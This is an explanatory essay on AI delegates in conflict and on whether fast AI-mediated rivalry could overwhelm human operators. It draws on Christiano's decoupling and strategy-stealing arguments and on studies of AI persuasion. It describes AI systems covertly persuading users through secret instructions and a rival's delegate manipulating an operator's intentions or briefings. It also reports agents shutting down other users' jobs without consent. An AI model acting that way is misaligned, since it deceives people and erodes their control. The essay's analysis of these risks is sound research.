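# Whether human operators could be overwhelmed by fast AI-mediated conflict, and what limits would prevent it

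## What it means to hand a conflict to AI systems

An AI delegate is an AI system that competes, negotiates or fights for a person, firm or state. Delegates have haggled over second-hand goods in a company experiment, and armed forces use AI systems that recommend targets. Much of the appeal of such systems is that they work faster than people and in many places at once. For the same reason, some researchers worry that a conflict between delegates could become too fast, too strange or too manipulative for the humans nominally in charge to handle.

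Suppose Alice and Bob claim the same island, and each has an AI system. Alice's system earns money for her, guards her computers, argues her claim in public and, if fighting starts, flies her drones. Bob's does the same for him. The AI systems are delegates, and Alice and Bob are their principals, meaning the people, firms or states they act for. An operator is the human who instructs or supervises a delegate. If Alice gives the orders herself, she is both principal and operator. If the claimant is a country, the country is the principal, and the operator may be an officer who had no part in the decision to enter the conflict. Delegated competition is rivalry in which delegates carry out most of the tasks.

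### Where delegates compete

Four arenas matter most: war, markets, cyber operations and political persuasion.

Militaries have so far delegated only part of the work of war to AI systems. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they did so with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer writing in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven and related systems combined hundreds of intelligence sources and recommended targets, and military staff reviewed the output.

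Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes complete delegation in a small and friendly setting, a week-long market among 69 employees of the company, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Agents running on Claude then posted offers, bargained and closed deals without ever going back to the humans for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

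AI delegates can themselves become targets in cyber operations. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of hacking a rival's AI system to limit its resources or its capacity to operate. One side's delegate might do this to the other's just before a negotiation. Hammond and colleagues argue that if AI systems improve more at attack than at defence, such coercion could take fewer resources, become more common and perhaps be harder to detect.

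In political persuasion, the contest is over what people think. States already run disinformation campaigns on social media. With AI delegates, Alice could send every inhabitant of the island a different message, and Bob could answer each one within seconds. He could also send some messages to Alice.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three categories, and they fit any delegate:

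- With a human in the loop, the system acts only on a human's command.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human oversees it and can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input.

Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on how effective the supervision is. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human overseer as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, conceded in an article published the same year that an override would be ineffective if the operator rubber-stamped each engagement. The US Defense Department's definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in Heller (2023), is broader. It includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which select and engage targets without further input once activated, although the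 operator can override them.

The useful measure for an operator is the correction delay, the time between an automated action and the moment a human can understand it and stop or reverse it. If Alice needs ten minutes to understand what her drones are doing and the damage is done in two, she cannot stop it in time, even if her console has a stop button. Some designs make correction impossible. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), gives the example of AI embedded in the hardware of a cruise missile or a submarine, where nobody can correct its errors during a mission.

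A person can be in the loop for one decision and out of it for those that follow. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) grants that the phrase "in the loop" is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes, but the picture leaves out this distinction. In an example from *Principles into Practice*, a pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires a guided missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for anything afterwards. The employees in Anthropic's market were in a similar position, because they had a say in the interview but not during the bargaining.

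### Why obedient delegates are enough

Much writing about dangerous AI concerns systems that pursue their own aims. But fast AI-mediated conflict could overwhelm human operators even if the systems are intent-aligned, meaning that they are trying to do what their operators want them to do. This standard definition comes from AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018).

This definition of alignment covers an AI's motive but not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. A real agent in Anthropic's market made the same kind of mistake when it bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned. An aligned AI should also consider whether to stop and ask, and it can misjudge that too.

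Aligning each AI system with its operator does not resolve conflicts between operators. If Alice and Bob want incompatible things, even perfectly loyal AI delegates will pursue incompatible goals. Hammond and colleagues make this general point and add that delegation could increase the speed and scale of conflict. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user well, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody gets a table. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes "direct" alignment, with an agent's own user or operator, from "social" alignment, with a wider range of people and goals.

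An experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) supports this. In an imaginary laboratory, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance of AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. Either a single AI agent served everyone, or each researcher had a separate agent that could message the others. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the highest possible value of completed work, and the separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

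Opus 5 agents never shut down another researcher's job without consent, so sabotage does not explain the gap for that model. Agents running on some other companies' models did so several times per trial. A larger part of the problem was that many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. When the experimenters added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent had. The experiment differs considerably from war, since the users' requests left room for compromise and nobody was attacking anybody. But it shows that agents can each work for their own user and still leave the users worse off as a group.

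The same structure could do more harm with weapons. Marwala describes a feedback loop between two states that could also occur on the island. Alice has told her delegate to raise her defences if an attack looks likely. It estimates a 70% chance of attack and sends up her drones. Bob's delegate has the same orders and takes the drones as a sign of an imminent attack, so it readies his. Alice's delegate then takes this as confirmation that Bob is about to attack. Both systems have followed their instructions, but they are moving towards a fight that neither Alice nor Bob ordered.

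### Three ways a conflict can overwhelm an operator

An operator can have too little time to act or too little understanding to judge, and the conflict can also change what the operator wants. These problems often occur together, but solving one can leave the others unsolved, so each needs separate attention.

The most familiar problem is a shortage of time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI had helped cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official judging from outside the operation, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence on a target is "exceedingly small". A thousand targets in a day works out at one every 86 seconds, though that average is a poor guide to the time spent on any single decision, since many people can review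 targets in parallel. Other former officials also told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the humans may have been unable to keep up.

Crews can be overwhelmed even without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. AI increases the pace and volume of what a crew must handle. Limits on how fast and how far automated systems may act can give operators more time. One example is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts automated activity when it crosses a set threshold.

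More time would not help an operator who cannot understand what she sees. Alice could spend a whole afternoon considering her delegate's advice and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. Marwala argues that in war, a fast but opaque system is far more dangerous than a slightly slower one that people can interpret, because it can respond without giving commanders the context to judge whether the response is justified.

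The person harmed by the misunderstanding may also not notice it. In two of four parallel versions of its market, Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, and others Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus got $2.68 more on average when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Telling an agent to bargain hard also had no statistically significant effect on prices, after the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices these participants had set. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and an operator with more at stake might check the results more carefully.

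When the problem is that operators lack understanding, the fitting limit is a reserved decision, which only a human may take under a law, policy or agreement. This works only if the decision reaches that human in a form she can judge. Otherwise she merely approves what the system proposes, like the rubber stamp Thurnher describes.

The remaining danger is that the conflict changes what the people in charge want, which is harder to see because they do not feel they are losing control. Bob's delegate might work on Alice herself. It could shape the news that reaches her, or play on her fears, until she orders something she would once have refused. Her own delegate would then carry out the order, as an intent-aligned system should. Such a change can also happen without anyone planning it. O'Connor quotes Feldstein's view that American leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" in Iran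 and focused on the number of targets struck at the expense of their wider objectives. If he is right, this may be a mild case of the means of fighting changing leaders' aims, though leaders made the same mistake long before AI.

The limits relevant to Alice's case restrict what rivals may fight over and what they may threaten, so that an operator's beliefs, sources of information and personal safety stay outside the conflict. Slowing the conflict down or reserving more decisions for Alice would not protect her, because she would use the extra time and authority to approve what the conflict had led her to want. Reserving decisions for her might even give Bob more reason to manipulate her.

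### The dispute

The question took its present form in 2021, when Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021), published an essay suggesting that people could let aligned AI systems compete for them while they worked out, in safety, what they wanted. A reader replied that the human operators would soon be caught up in the conflict anyway, unless something put strong limits on it.

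Military thinking is similarly divided. Some people value speed, as Cooper did in March 2026 when he said AI tools would let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Others fear a flash war, the defence analyst Paul Scharre's term for automated military systems escalating faster than humans can intervene.

Both disputes stem from a disagreement about whether rivals can show restraint without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems that act and adapt on their own to outcompete systems with humans in the loop. If that holds in a given arena, Alice loses some advantage with every decision she keeps for herself, and she may continue to keep those decisions only if Bob does the same.

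## The case that AI delegates could shield people from conflict

Christiano set out his hope in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean people thinking about what they want, learning about the world, talking to one another and settling their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He worries that competition shapes deliberation and will shape it more as AI systems make competition faster and more complex.

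In his account, competition rewards people for becoming good at winning. It pushes them to delegate to whichever AI is ready first and to adopt whatever ideology spreads best. To deliberate well, people need the time and safety to change in ways they choose, to hold views because they believe them, and to hand a decision to an AI only when they trust its judgement above their own. If Alice spends twenty years fighting Bob for the island, she may come to care more about beating him than about why she wanted the island.

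### Pausing and decoupling

Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano calls this "a tall order", because they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. Many pauses would also shift the balance of power, for example by making AI or military strength less valuable to the side that has more of it. He does not dismiss the idea, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people need a stopgap.

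As a stopgap, he proposes decoupling, in which Alice and Bob keep competing but prevent the competition from affecting the outcome of their deliberation. (A pause is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.) People can do a little of this without AI by competing now and deliberating afterward, or by leaving the deliberation to their descendants, but years of competition will have changed whoever deliberates.

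With aligned delegates, Alice and Bob would not have to compete in person, because the delegates would make money, fight wars and keep them safe. Once Alice and Bob had a clearer sense of what they wanted, they would direct how the delegates used the influence they had gathered. Eventually human effort would add so little to the competition that Alice and Bob could spend their time deliberating instead.

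Alice would stay in charge only in the sense that she decides what her winnings are for. By design, she would take no part in conducting the conflict. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future of AI, illustrates this kind of control with a parent who hires a security guard. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. Carlsmith expects that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, though human values could still compete if capable AI systems served them. He also calls the idea of an AI assistant that fights wars for its owner a "really messed up vision" in several ways, but thinks its core is worth examining.

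Some people would lose out from decoupling. Limits on advertising would hurt those with money to spend, and limits on shouting people down would hurt those whose views do well in shouting matches. Christiano expects some of them to use these advantages while they can. He also expects conflict between people who prefer a pause and people who prefer to decouple.

### How a delegate could keep up

Alice seems to start at a disadvantage because she does not yet know what she wants. Suppose Bob wants only to cover the island in solar panels. His delegate can begin at once, while Alice's has to gather influence that will be useful whatever she decides.

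Christiano (2019) had already proposed a reason to think this handicap is small. *The strategy-stealing assumption* holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence that serves many ends, as money does. The post is about competition with unaligned AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to two people who each have an AI delegate. One person's delegate can copy what the other's does, except that, as the post puts it, the money goes into a different bank account.

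The name comes from a game theory proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Copying a rival's strategy could protect a person's share of resources. Suppose Alice owns three quarters of the island's wealth, Bob owns one quarter, and their delegates are equally capable. Alice's delegate divides her wealth into three parts, each as large as Bob's, and manages each part with the strategy Bob's delegate uses. There are now four identical competitors. If total wealth is fixed, each can expect to end up with a quarter, so Alice can expect to keep her three quarters.

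Bob has no such guarantee, so the assumption is most reassuring to whoever is already ahead. Some strategies work only on a large scale, and Bob cannot copy them with only a quarter of the wealth. If Alice's three parts do better by working together, he ends up with less than he started with.

For copying to work in a real conflict, several things must hold:

- Alice's delegate must be about as capable as Bob's, so making it aligned must not have weakened it.
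- Influence that is useful for many purposes must be about as easy to gain as influence for a single purpose.
- Alice must begin with enough resources to carry out her rivals' strategies.
- She must be willing to do what her rivals do, and able to survive what they do to her.

Christiano himself listed ten ways the assumption could fail besides a failure to solve alignment. Several concern human fragility. People need to survive, and they need to interact with the outside world without losing their sanity. An AI system without these needs can devote all its resources to winning. It might also threaten to kill humans, who may have no equally frightening threat to make in return. Some groups may also want others to have less, in which case they can gain by destroying resources.

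The imbalance is smaller when both principals are human, since Bob is as easy to kill as Alice. It grows again if one of them cares less about casualties. For example, a government indifferent to its own citizens' deaths can make threats that a more humane rival cannot.

Speed creates other exceptions. In the comments on the 2019 post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had debated these questions with Christiano for years, pointed out that keeping one's share of influence may not be enough if speed matters. Carlsmith adds that agents who reflect less may have an advantage over more cautious ones, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. His extreme case is a "locust-like" value system, which aims only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A rival with those values might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, a strategy that anyone who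 wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not copy.

Carlsmith separates these failures from contests that leave every side worse off, such as arms races. Copying a rival's strategy protects Alice's share but not the size of the total. She and Bob could build weapons at the same rate, fight to a draw and each keep half of a ruined island. Both would have preferred an agreement, so negotiation might work. A locust-like rival would refuse one because it wants what the agreement would prevent. Carlsmith says the classic answer in that case is to prevent or constrain the competition. Delegates could therefore fail to keep people safe even if the strategy-stealing assumption is entirely true.

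### What the shield requires

Christiano concludes in the 2021 essay that if the delegates are competent enough to keep people safe and isolate them from the fallout of the competition, the outcome of deliberation will not depend much on that competition.

Physical safety is the more obvious requirement, but delegates would also have to isolate Alice from the fallout, since she could be unhurt and still spend the war worrying about food shortages and reading about her losses. They would have to shield her from what rivals say to her as well, and Christiano doubts that delegates can fully screen off persuasion. The contest could also affect her negotiations with Bob. If the two negotiate slowly while their delegates compete at full speed, one of them may become vastly more powerful before they agree on anything, and they would lose the chance to bargain while neither knew who would win. Christiano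 had no real solution to this, though it worried him less than persuasion did.

The plan also requires instructions that a delegate can follow before its user has decided what she wants. If Alice's delegate has to keep asking her, she has to deliberate at the pace of the conflict. Dai criticized this part of the plan in 2019, arguing that users make all kinds of mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will lose to one that does not. Christiano replied that he had in mind orders like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable".

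Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described systems with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that Christiano was unintentionally assuming narrow preferences when arguing that AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were a step towards building more capable ones. He said the AI that people eventually used would follow the preferences they would have after reflection, including a preference to remain in control.

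That reply makes the order broad enough to wait for years, but it leaves nearly every decision in the conflict to the delegate. Alice must trust it to judge which resources will matter, which risks she would accept and what she would think if she knew more. In the same exchange, Christiano assumed that a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control. Under his proposal, she does not have to follow the conflict, but she depends on a system whose conduct she cannot check.

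The closest thing to a working example is Anthropic's week-long staff market, in which AI agents did all the bargaining. The employees stayed safe, but nobody was trying to harm them.

### How long the shield would have to hold

Christiano had imagined a much longer period of deliberation. A reader of the 2021 essay asked what would happen if rivals raced to settle space while people on Earth were still deliberating. Christiano first answered that, once technology is mature, deliberation could probably run roughly a million times faster than in biological humans. At that rate, ten years of thinking would take about five minutes. The reader pointed out that this would not help if biological humans had to take part, and Christiano agreed that they would be slow.

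He said he had been imagining ten years or more of human deliberation, perhaps as much as a generation, but "that might just not be realistic". He did not know whether competition would pause long enough for deliberation among biological humans to matter. His best guess was that many people would continue deliberating on Earth for years or decades. Before that, "agreements (reached at high speed)" would keep their slowness from leaving them far behind. He said even this outcome was not that likely.

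The essay describes delegates that compete while people think. These comments change the proposal considerably by adding a settlement that limits what slow thinkers can lose. If the parties have to reach that settlement quickly, AI systems will presumably do much of the negotiating, and Alice's chance to think for ten years would then depend on terms she had little time to read.

Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose around a billionth of the total value, so the pressure to hurry comes almost entirely from rivals. This is a guess about the very distant future and does not apply to a war on the island, where a day's delay could decide the outcome.

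AI might shorten the wait by helping people think. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that humanity might spend 10,000 years on a "long reflection" about its values, and some researchers now take seriously the idea that weeks or months would be enough. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, argues that this confuses learning with changing one's values. AI can greatly speed up learning, but if an AI simulates a wiser version of Alice and tells her that this version would give up her wish for revenge, Alice still wants revenge. Torges thinks that her values can change only through her own experience and practice, which take place on the timescale of a human life.

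If Torges is right, even a generation may not be too long. His argument is philosophical, and he grants that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts, if there are any. He also predicts that people will soon defer to AI systems on factual questions, partly because selection will favour those who defer quickly. Competition would then shape deliberation again, even with a capable delegate guarding Alice.

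Another way to remove the difference in speed is to delegate the deliberation as well. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose AI representatives that deliberate for their users, because human attention limits how many people can take part in person. Christiano's plan delegates the fighting so that the deliberation stays human. He can imagine people eventually entrusting deliberation to an AI that works out what they would want, but only when everyone is ready, and many years after this first becomes possible.

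### Competition as a check on deliberation

Christiano himself worries about losing competition as a check on people's thinking, a prospect he finds "scary". At present, people who reason poorly tend to lose influence to those who are more careful or better informed. In a perfectly decoupled world, the resources a person ends up with would not depend on how well she deliberates. Someone who never considered what her resources were for would keep them, and so would a community whose habits of reasoning led it to absurd conclusions. A careless group might deliberate for so long that it eventually built a misaligned AI or drove itself insane.

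Someone who deliberates carefully could impose some of this discipline on herself by noticing which of her choices would make her lose in open competition and asking whether she still endorsed them. Christiano feared that most people are not careful enough for this to suffice. He still favoured decoupling on balance, but hoped people would keep some of the benefits of competition, for instance by agreeing on safe areas in which to compete.

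Dai thought the problem might go much deeper, because human deliberation may have got as far as it did only through competition. In his account, European Enlightenment standards of reasoning spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift like clothing fashions, since people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. New technology could also disrupt them, as Dai thought cable news and social media had. He also asked what would motivate people to reason in public once AI assistants had taken over the competition for status and resources that now drives much of it.

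Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. He noted that violence and insecure property are essential to many of the cases where societies do backslide, and his version of decoupling would protect people from both. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but said he was watching a severe decline happen. He cited personal attacks in local policy debates and his failure to convince people close to him that the 2020 US election had not been stolen. These anecdotes show that people can reason badly for a while, which Christiano did not dispute. They also come from a society full of competition, so they do little to support the idea that competition prevents the problem.

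Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would destroy more than 50% of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, would destroy 10%, and "hard" ones a further 10%. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, giving up competition as a check would lose roughly five percentage points of that value, a loss he could accept if decoupling prevented greater ones. Neither man derived his numbers from data, and Christiano warned that the categories had fuzzy borders.

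They agreed on more than these guesses suggest. Christiano thought bad deliberation was about as important a problem as AI alignment but received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. Within the easy category, he worried most that people might use AI to lock in a bad view before they had a chance to reconsider it.

In a later discussion, Dai argued that a solution seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. People would need an account of the right way to reflect on their values that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. Shielding Alice from conflict for ten years would not provide that account. Another participant in the discussion described Dai's "plan A" as a pause in AI development. This would be narrower than the halt to all competition that Christiano considered, but rivals would still have to agree to it.

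## The case that the people in charge would be swept up anyway

The opposing case comes from the reader who replied to Christiano's 2021 essay in a short comment. The reader accepted that the delegates would be loyal. In steps, the argument goes as follows:

1. An intent-aligned delegate does what its operator intends, so a rival can attack by changing what the operator intends.
2. In a strange or complex enough situation, the operator may not know what she intends, and the delegate may be unable to infer it with confidence.
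3. To find out what she wants, the operator has to deliberate, and decoupling was an attempt to keep deliberation away from the conflict.
4. Competition without limits keeps spreading and growing stranger, through arms races, surprise tactics that fall outside a rival's concepts, and new technology.
5. The conflict therefore overwhelms the operators quickly, unless something limits it strongly.

Step 1 alone could overwhelm an operator, even in a conflict without surprises. Steps 2 to 4 depend on one another, because a baffling situation that came up once a decade would do little harm. The reader drew an analogy to state-run disinformation campaigns on social media and presented the conclusion as what they imagined would happen.

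### Changing what the operator wants

The first step follows almost directly from the definition of intent alignment. If Bob manipulates Alice, her delegate could protect her earlier wishes only by overruling her present ones, and then she would no longer be in charge. Christiano agreed that intent alignment does not solve this problem. He added that the possibility of manipulation gives each of them a reason to race to become smarter than the other, even if both would rather go slowly.

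How much this matters depends on how well AI systems can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a UK policy issue. They then exchanged messages with either an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

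The researchers gave the strongest human persuaders a good opportunity to do well. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

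The table shows how far each group shifted opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
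| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more.

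The AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

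Limiting how much and how fast Bob's delegate could write to Alice might therefore remove its advantage over human experts, though it would still be as persuasive as a coached champion. Alice's own delegate could check Bob's claims before she read them. The participants had no such help, so the result might be quite different when two AI systems compete for one person's opinion.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for someone who plans to deliberate for ten years and can return to each question later, but it would help Alice much less if she gave an irreversible order on the afternoon of the conversation.

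If Alice refused to talk to Bob's delegate, Bob might try to reach her through an AI system she already uses. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something similar with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. The voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

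The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Velez and colleagues found that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more chances encountered the argument more often but were no more persuaded. Even this restrained campaign made users rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and they were a little less willing to keep using it.

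An operator would give such a system far more chances to persuade her than these voters did, because she would discuss the conflict with it every day. A smaller test in the same study is closer to her situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income and five times that of the covert campaign. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.10.

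If Bob could slant Alice's daily briefings, he might gradually change her intentions without having a conversation that alarmed her. The participants in the experiments had less at stake than Alice, and unlike her they had no advisers and no particular reason to suspect an enemy. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. The experiments support the first step by showing that an attack on an operator's intentions could work, but they do not suggest that an AI can make a person want anything.

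### Defences against manipulation

*Diagonalization*, an essay about acting among people who may be deceiving you, proposes three kinds of defence: blinding yourself, eliminating the sources of deception and acting unpredictably. It grants that many effective defences, such as hiring independent auditors and building networks of trust, fit this scheme poorly. Alice could blind herself by refusing every message from Bob's side, but she would also miss honest arguments, which can arrive in the same conversation as attempts at manipulation. Christiano thinks people deliberate well partly by talking to those who disagree with them, and Alice and Bob cannot settle their dispute if neither listens.

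Christiano offered some partial remedies. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they were ready. They could keep dealing with each other in the meantime, though neither would really learn from the other. Another reader of the essay thought this might lead to small communities whose members trusted one another enough to deliberate, but who couldn't pass their insights to anyone else because of mistrust.

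Meeting again would also be difficult, because either side might have turned hostile while they were apart. Christiano suggested two approaches, which he called exotic. The sides could share detailed histories of what had happened to them, or each could join a new community built for the purpose, whose origins both could trust.

Alice and Bob could also agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such norms, or divide into communities that each had their own. Christiano thought people might need to make these agreements early, before someone could manipulate the social contract to gain power.

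Such an agreement needs a workable account of manipulation. In an earlier exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested matching the defence to the attack. If Bob tries to convince Alice of something false, her delegate should explain the possible error. If he threatens her, it should help her follow her preferred policy on threats. Dai replied that he had in mind attacks that imitate a normal conversation about philosophy or what one ought to do. A delegate could check every factual claim in such a conversation and find nothing to correct. Christiano expected this whole area to be "messy".

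### When the operator has no answer

The second and third steps do not require Bob to influence Alice. Suppose the island has 1,000 voters, and Alice has told her delegate how to deal with drones, hacking and advertising. At noon, Bob's delegate offers to pay each voter's electricity bills for life in exchange for the right to cast their vote in any future decision about who governs the island. The contracts take effect once 501 people have signed, and Alice's delegate expects that to happen by six o'clock.

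Alice has never considered such a scheme. It resembles a bribe, which she disapproves of, but also a welfare programme, which she likes, and an ordinary trade between adults, which she normally leaves people alone to make. Her delegate has three options.

If her delegate waits for her, she continues thinking undisturbed and learns in the evening that Bob controls every future vote. Bob's delegate also learns that if a tactic is new enough, it will go unanswered for an afternoon.

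The delegate can guess. It might copy the scheme and outbid Bob, and Alice could be horrified to end the day owning the votes of 501 neighbours. Or it might shut down the island's network until the offer lapses, which would also cut off the hospital. Alice has told the delegate nothing that approves or rules out either plan.

Alice's delegate can ask her what to do. The facts take ten minutes to explain, but she then has to decide whether people should be free to sell their votes. Normally she would talk that over with friends for weeks, and some of her friends have already signed. Bob's delegate can guess that she is deciding and send her arguments. At two o'clock it makes the islanders another offer, just as strange. Alice now has to deliberate about the subject of the conflict as fast as the conflict moves, while her rival tries to influence her.

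Bob's delegate can achieve this by finding moves that Alice's delegate cannot answer without her, even if it thinks no faster than hers. Slightly East of New's *the least expected* (2012), a blog post on strategy, points out that surprise often causes disorientation and hesitation. People conclude from this that they must act faster than their opponents, which can help but is not strictly necessary, especially outside war.

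Standing instructions would deal with many of these cases. Alice could tell her delegate in advance to keep her options open, which is much like the order Christiano had in mind to acquire flexible influence. The delegate might then ask a court to suspend the contracts, or offer every voter free legal advice if they wait a day before signing. This works well as long as the delegate has some easy and reversible way to gain time.

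It gives much less guidance when every move closes off an option. Outbidding Bob preserves Alice's chance to govern the island, but it means she can no longer govern without having bought votes. The delegate cannot tell which option matters more without knowing values she has yet to settle. If Bob knows her instructions, he can also create deadlines that no court could change.

A delegate could instead predict what Alice would say and act on that. This would spare her most interruptions, and she could later review a sample of the predictions and correct the mistakes. It should work well when she would reach the same answer however she reasonably thought it through. But if she has no settled view, her answer may depend on whether a friend first describes the scheme to her as bribery or as welfare. The delegate would have to choose which conversation to imagine, and that choice could determine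 the answer.

The best reply may be that the delegate can explain the situation. An unfamiliar tactic often serves a familiar purpose, so it raises no new question about what people want. Once Alice hears that Bob is about to buy permanent control of every vote, she may know at once that she wants to stop him. In that case her values were already clear and she lacked only the facts. The second step therefore applies to fewer cases than it first appears to.

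Explanations have limits too. They take up Alice's attention, and she can answer only so many questions in a day. She also depends on her delegate's choice of words, since calling the payments "bribes" in a summary would strongly influence her decision. She could ask for the best case on each side, but that takes longer to read.

Given these replies, the argument depends on how often such situations arise. A tactic forces Alice to deliberate under pressure only if it is urgent, is hard to reverse, and involves something she has not made up her mind about. A few such cases a year would be a burden, but several a day would leave her no time for the deliberation that the delegates were supposed to protect.

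### Whether the strange situations would keep coming

The fourth step is that competition without limits will keep producing these cases. In an arms race, one side's invention can force everyone else to respond. Christiano gave an example in a fictional account of the future that he published in 2021. In it, drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone being able to trace who is responsible, so every city has to install automated defences. Drones that somebody else built make it urgent for people to decide whether they want armed machines above their streets.

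Surprise is a more lasting reason that operators could be overwhelmed. The reader calls conflict "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns stop holding once rivals learn to exploit them. If Alice's delegate can handle every tactic it has seen, Bob's delegate has good reason to search for one that doesn't fit the concepts Alice's delegate uses, and this could continue for as long as the rivalry does.

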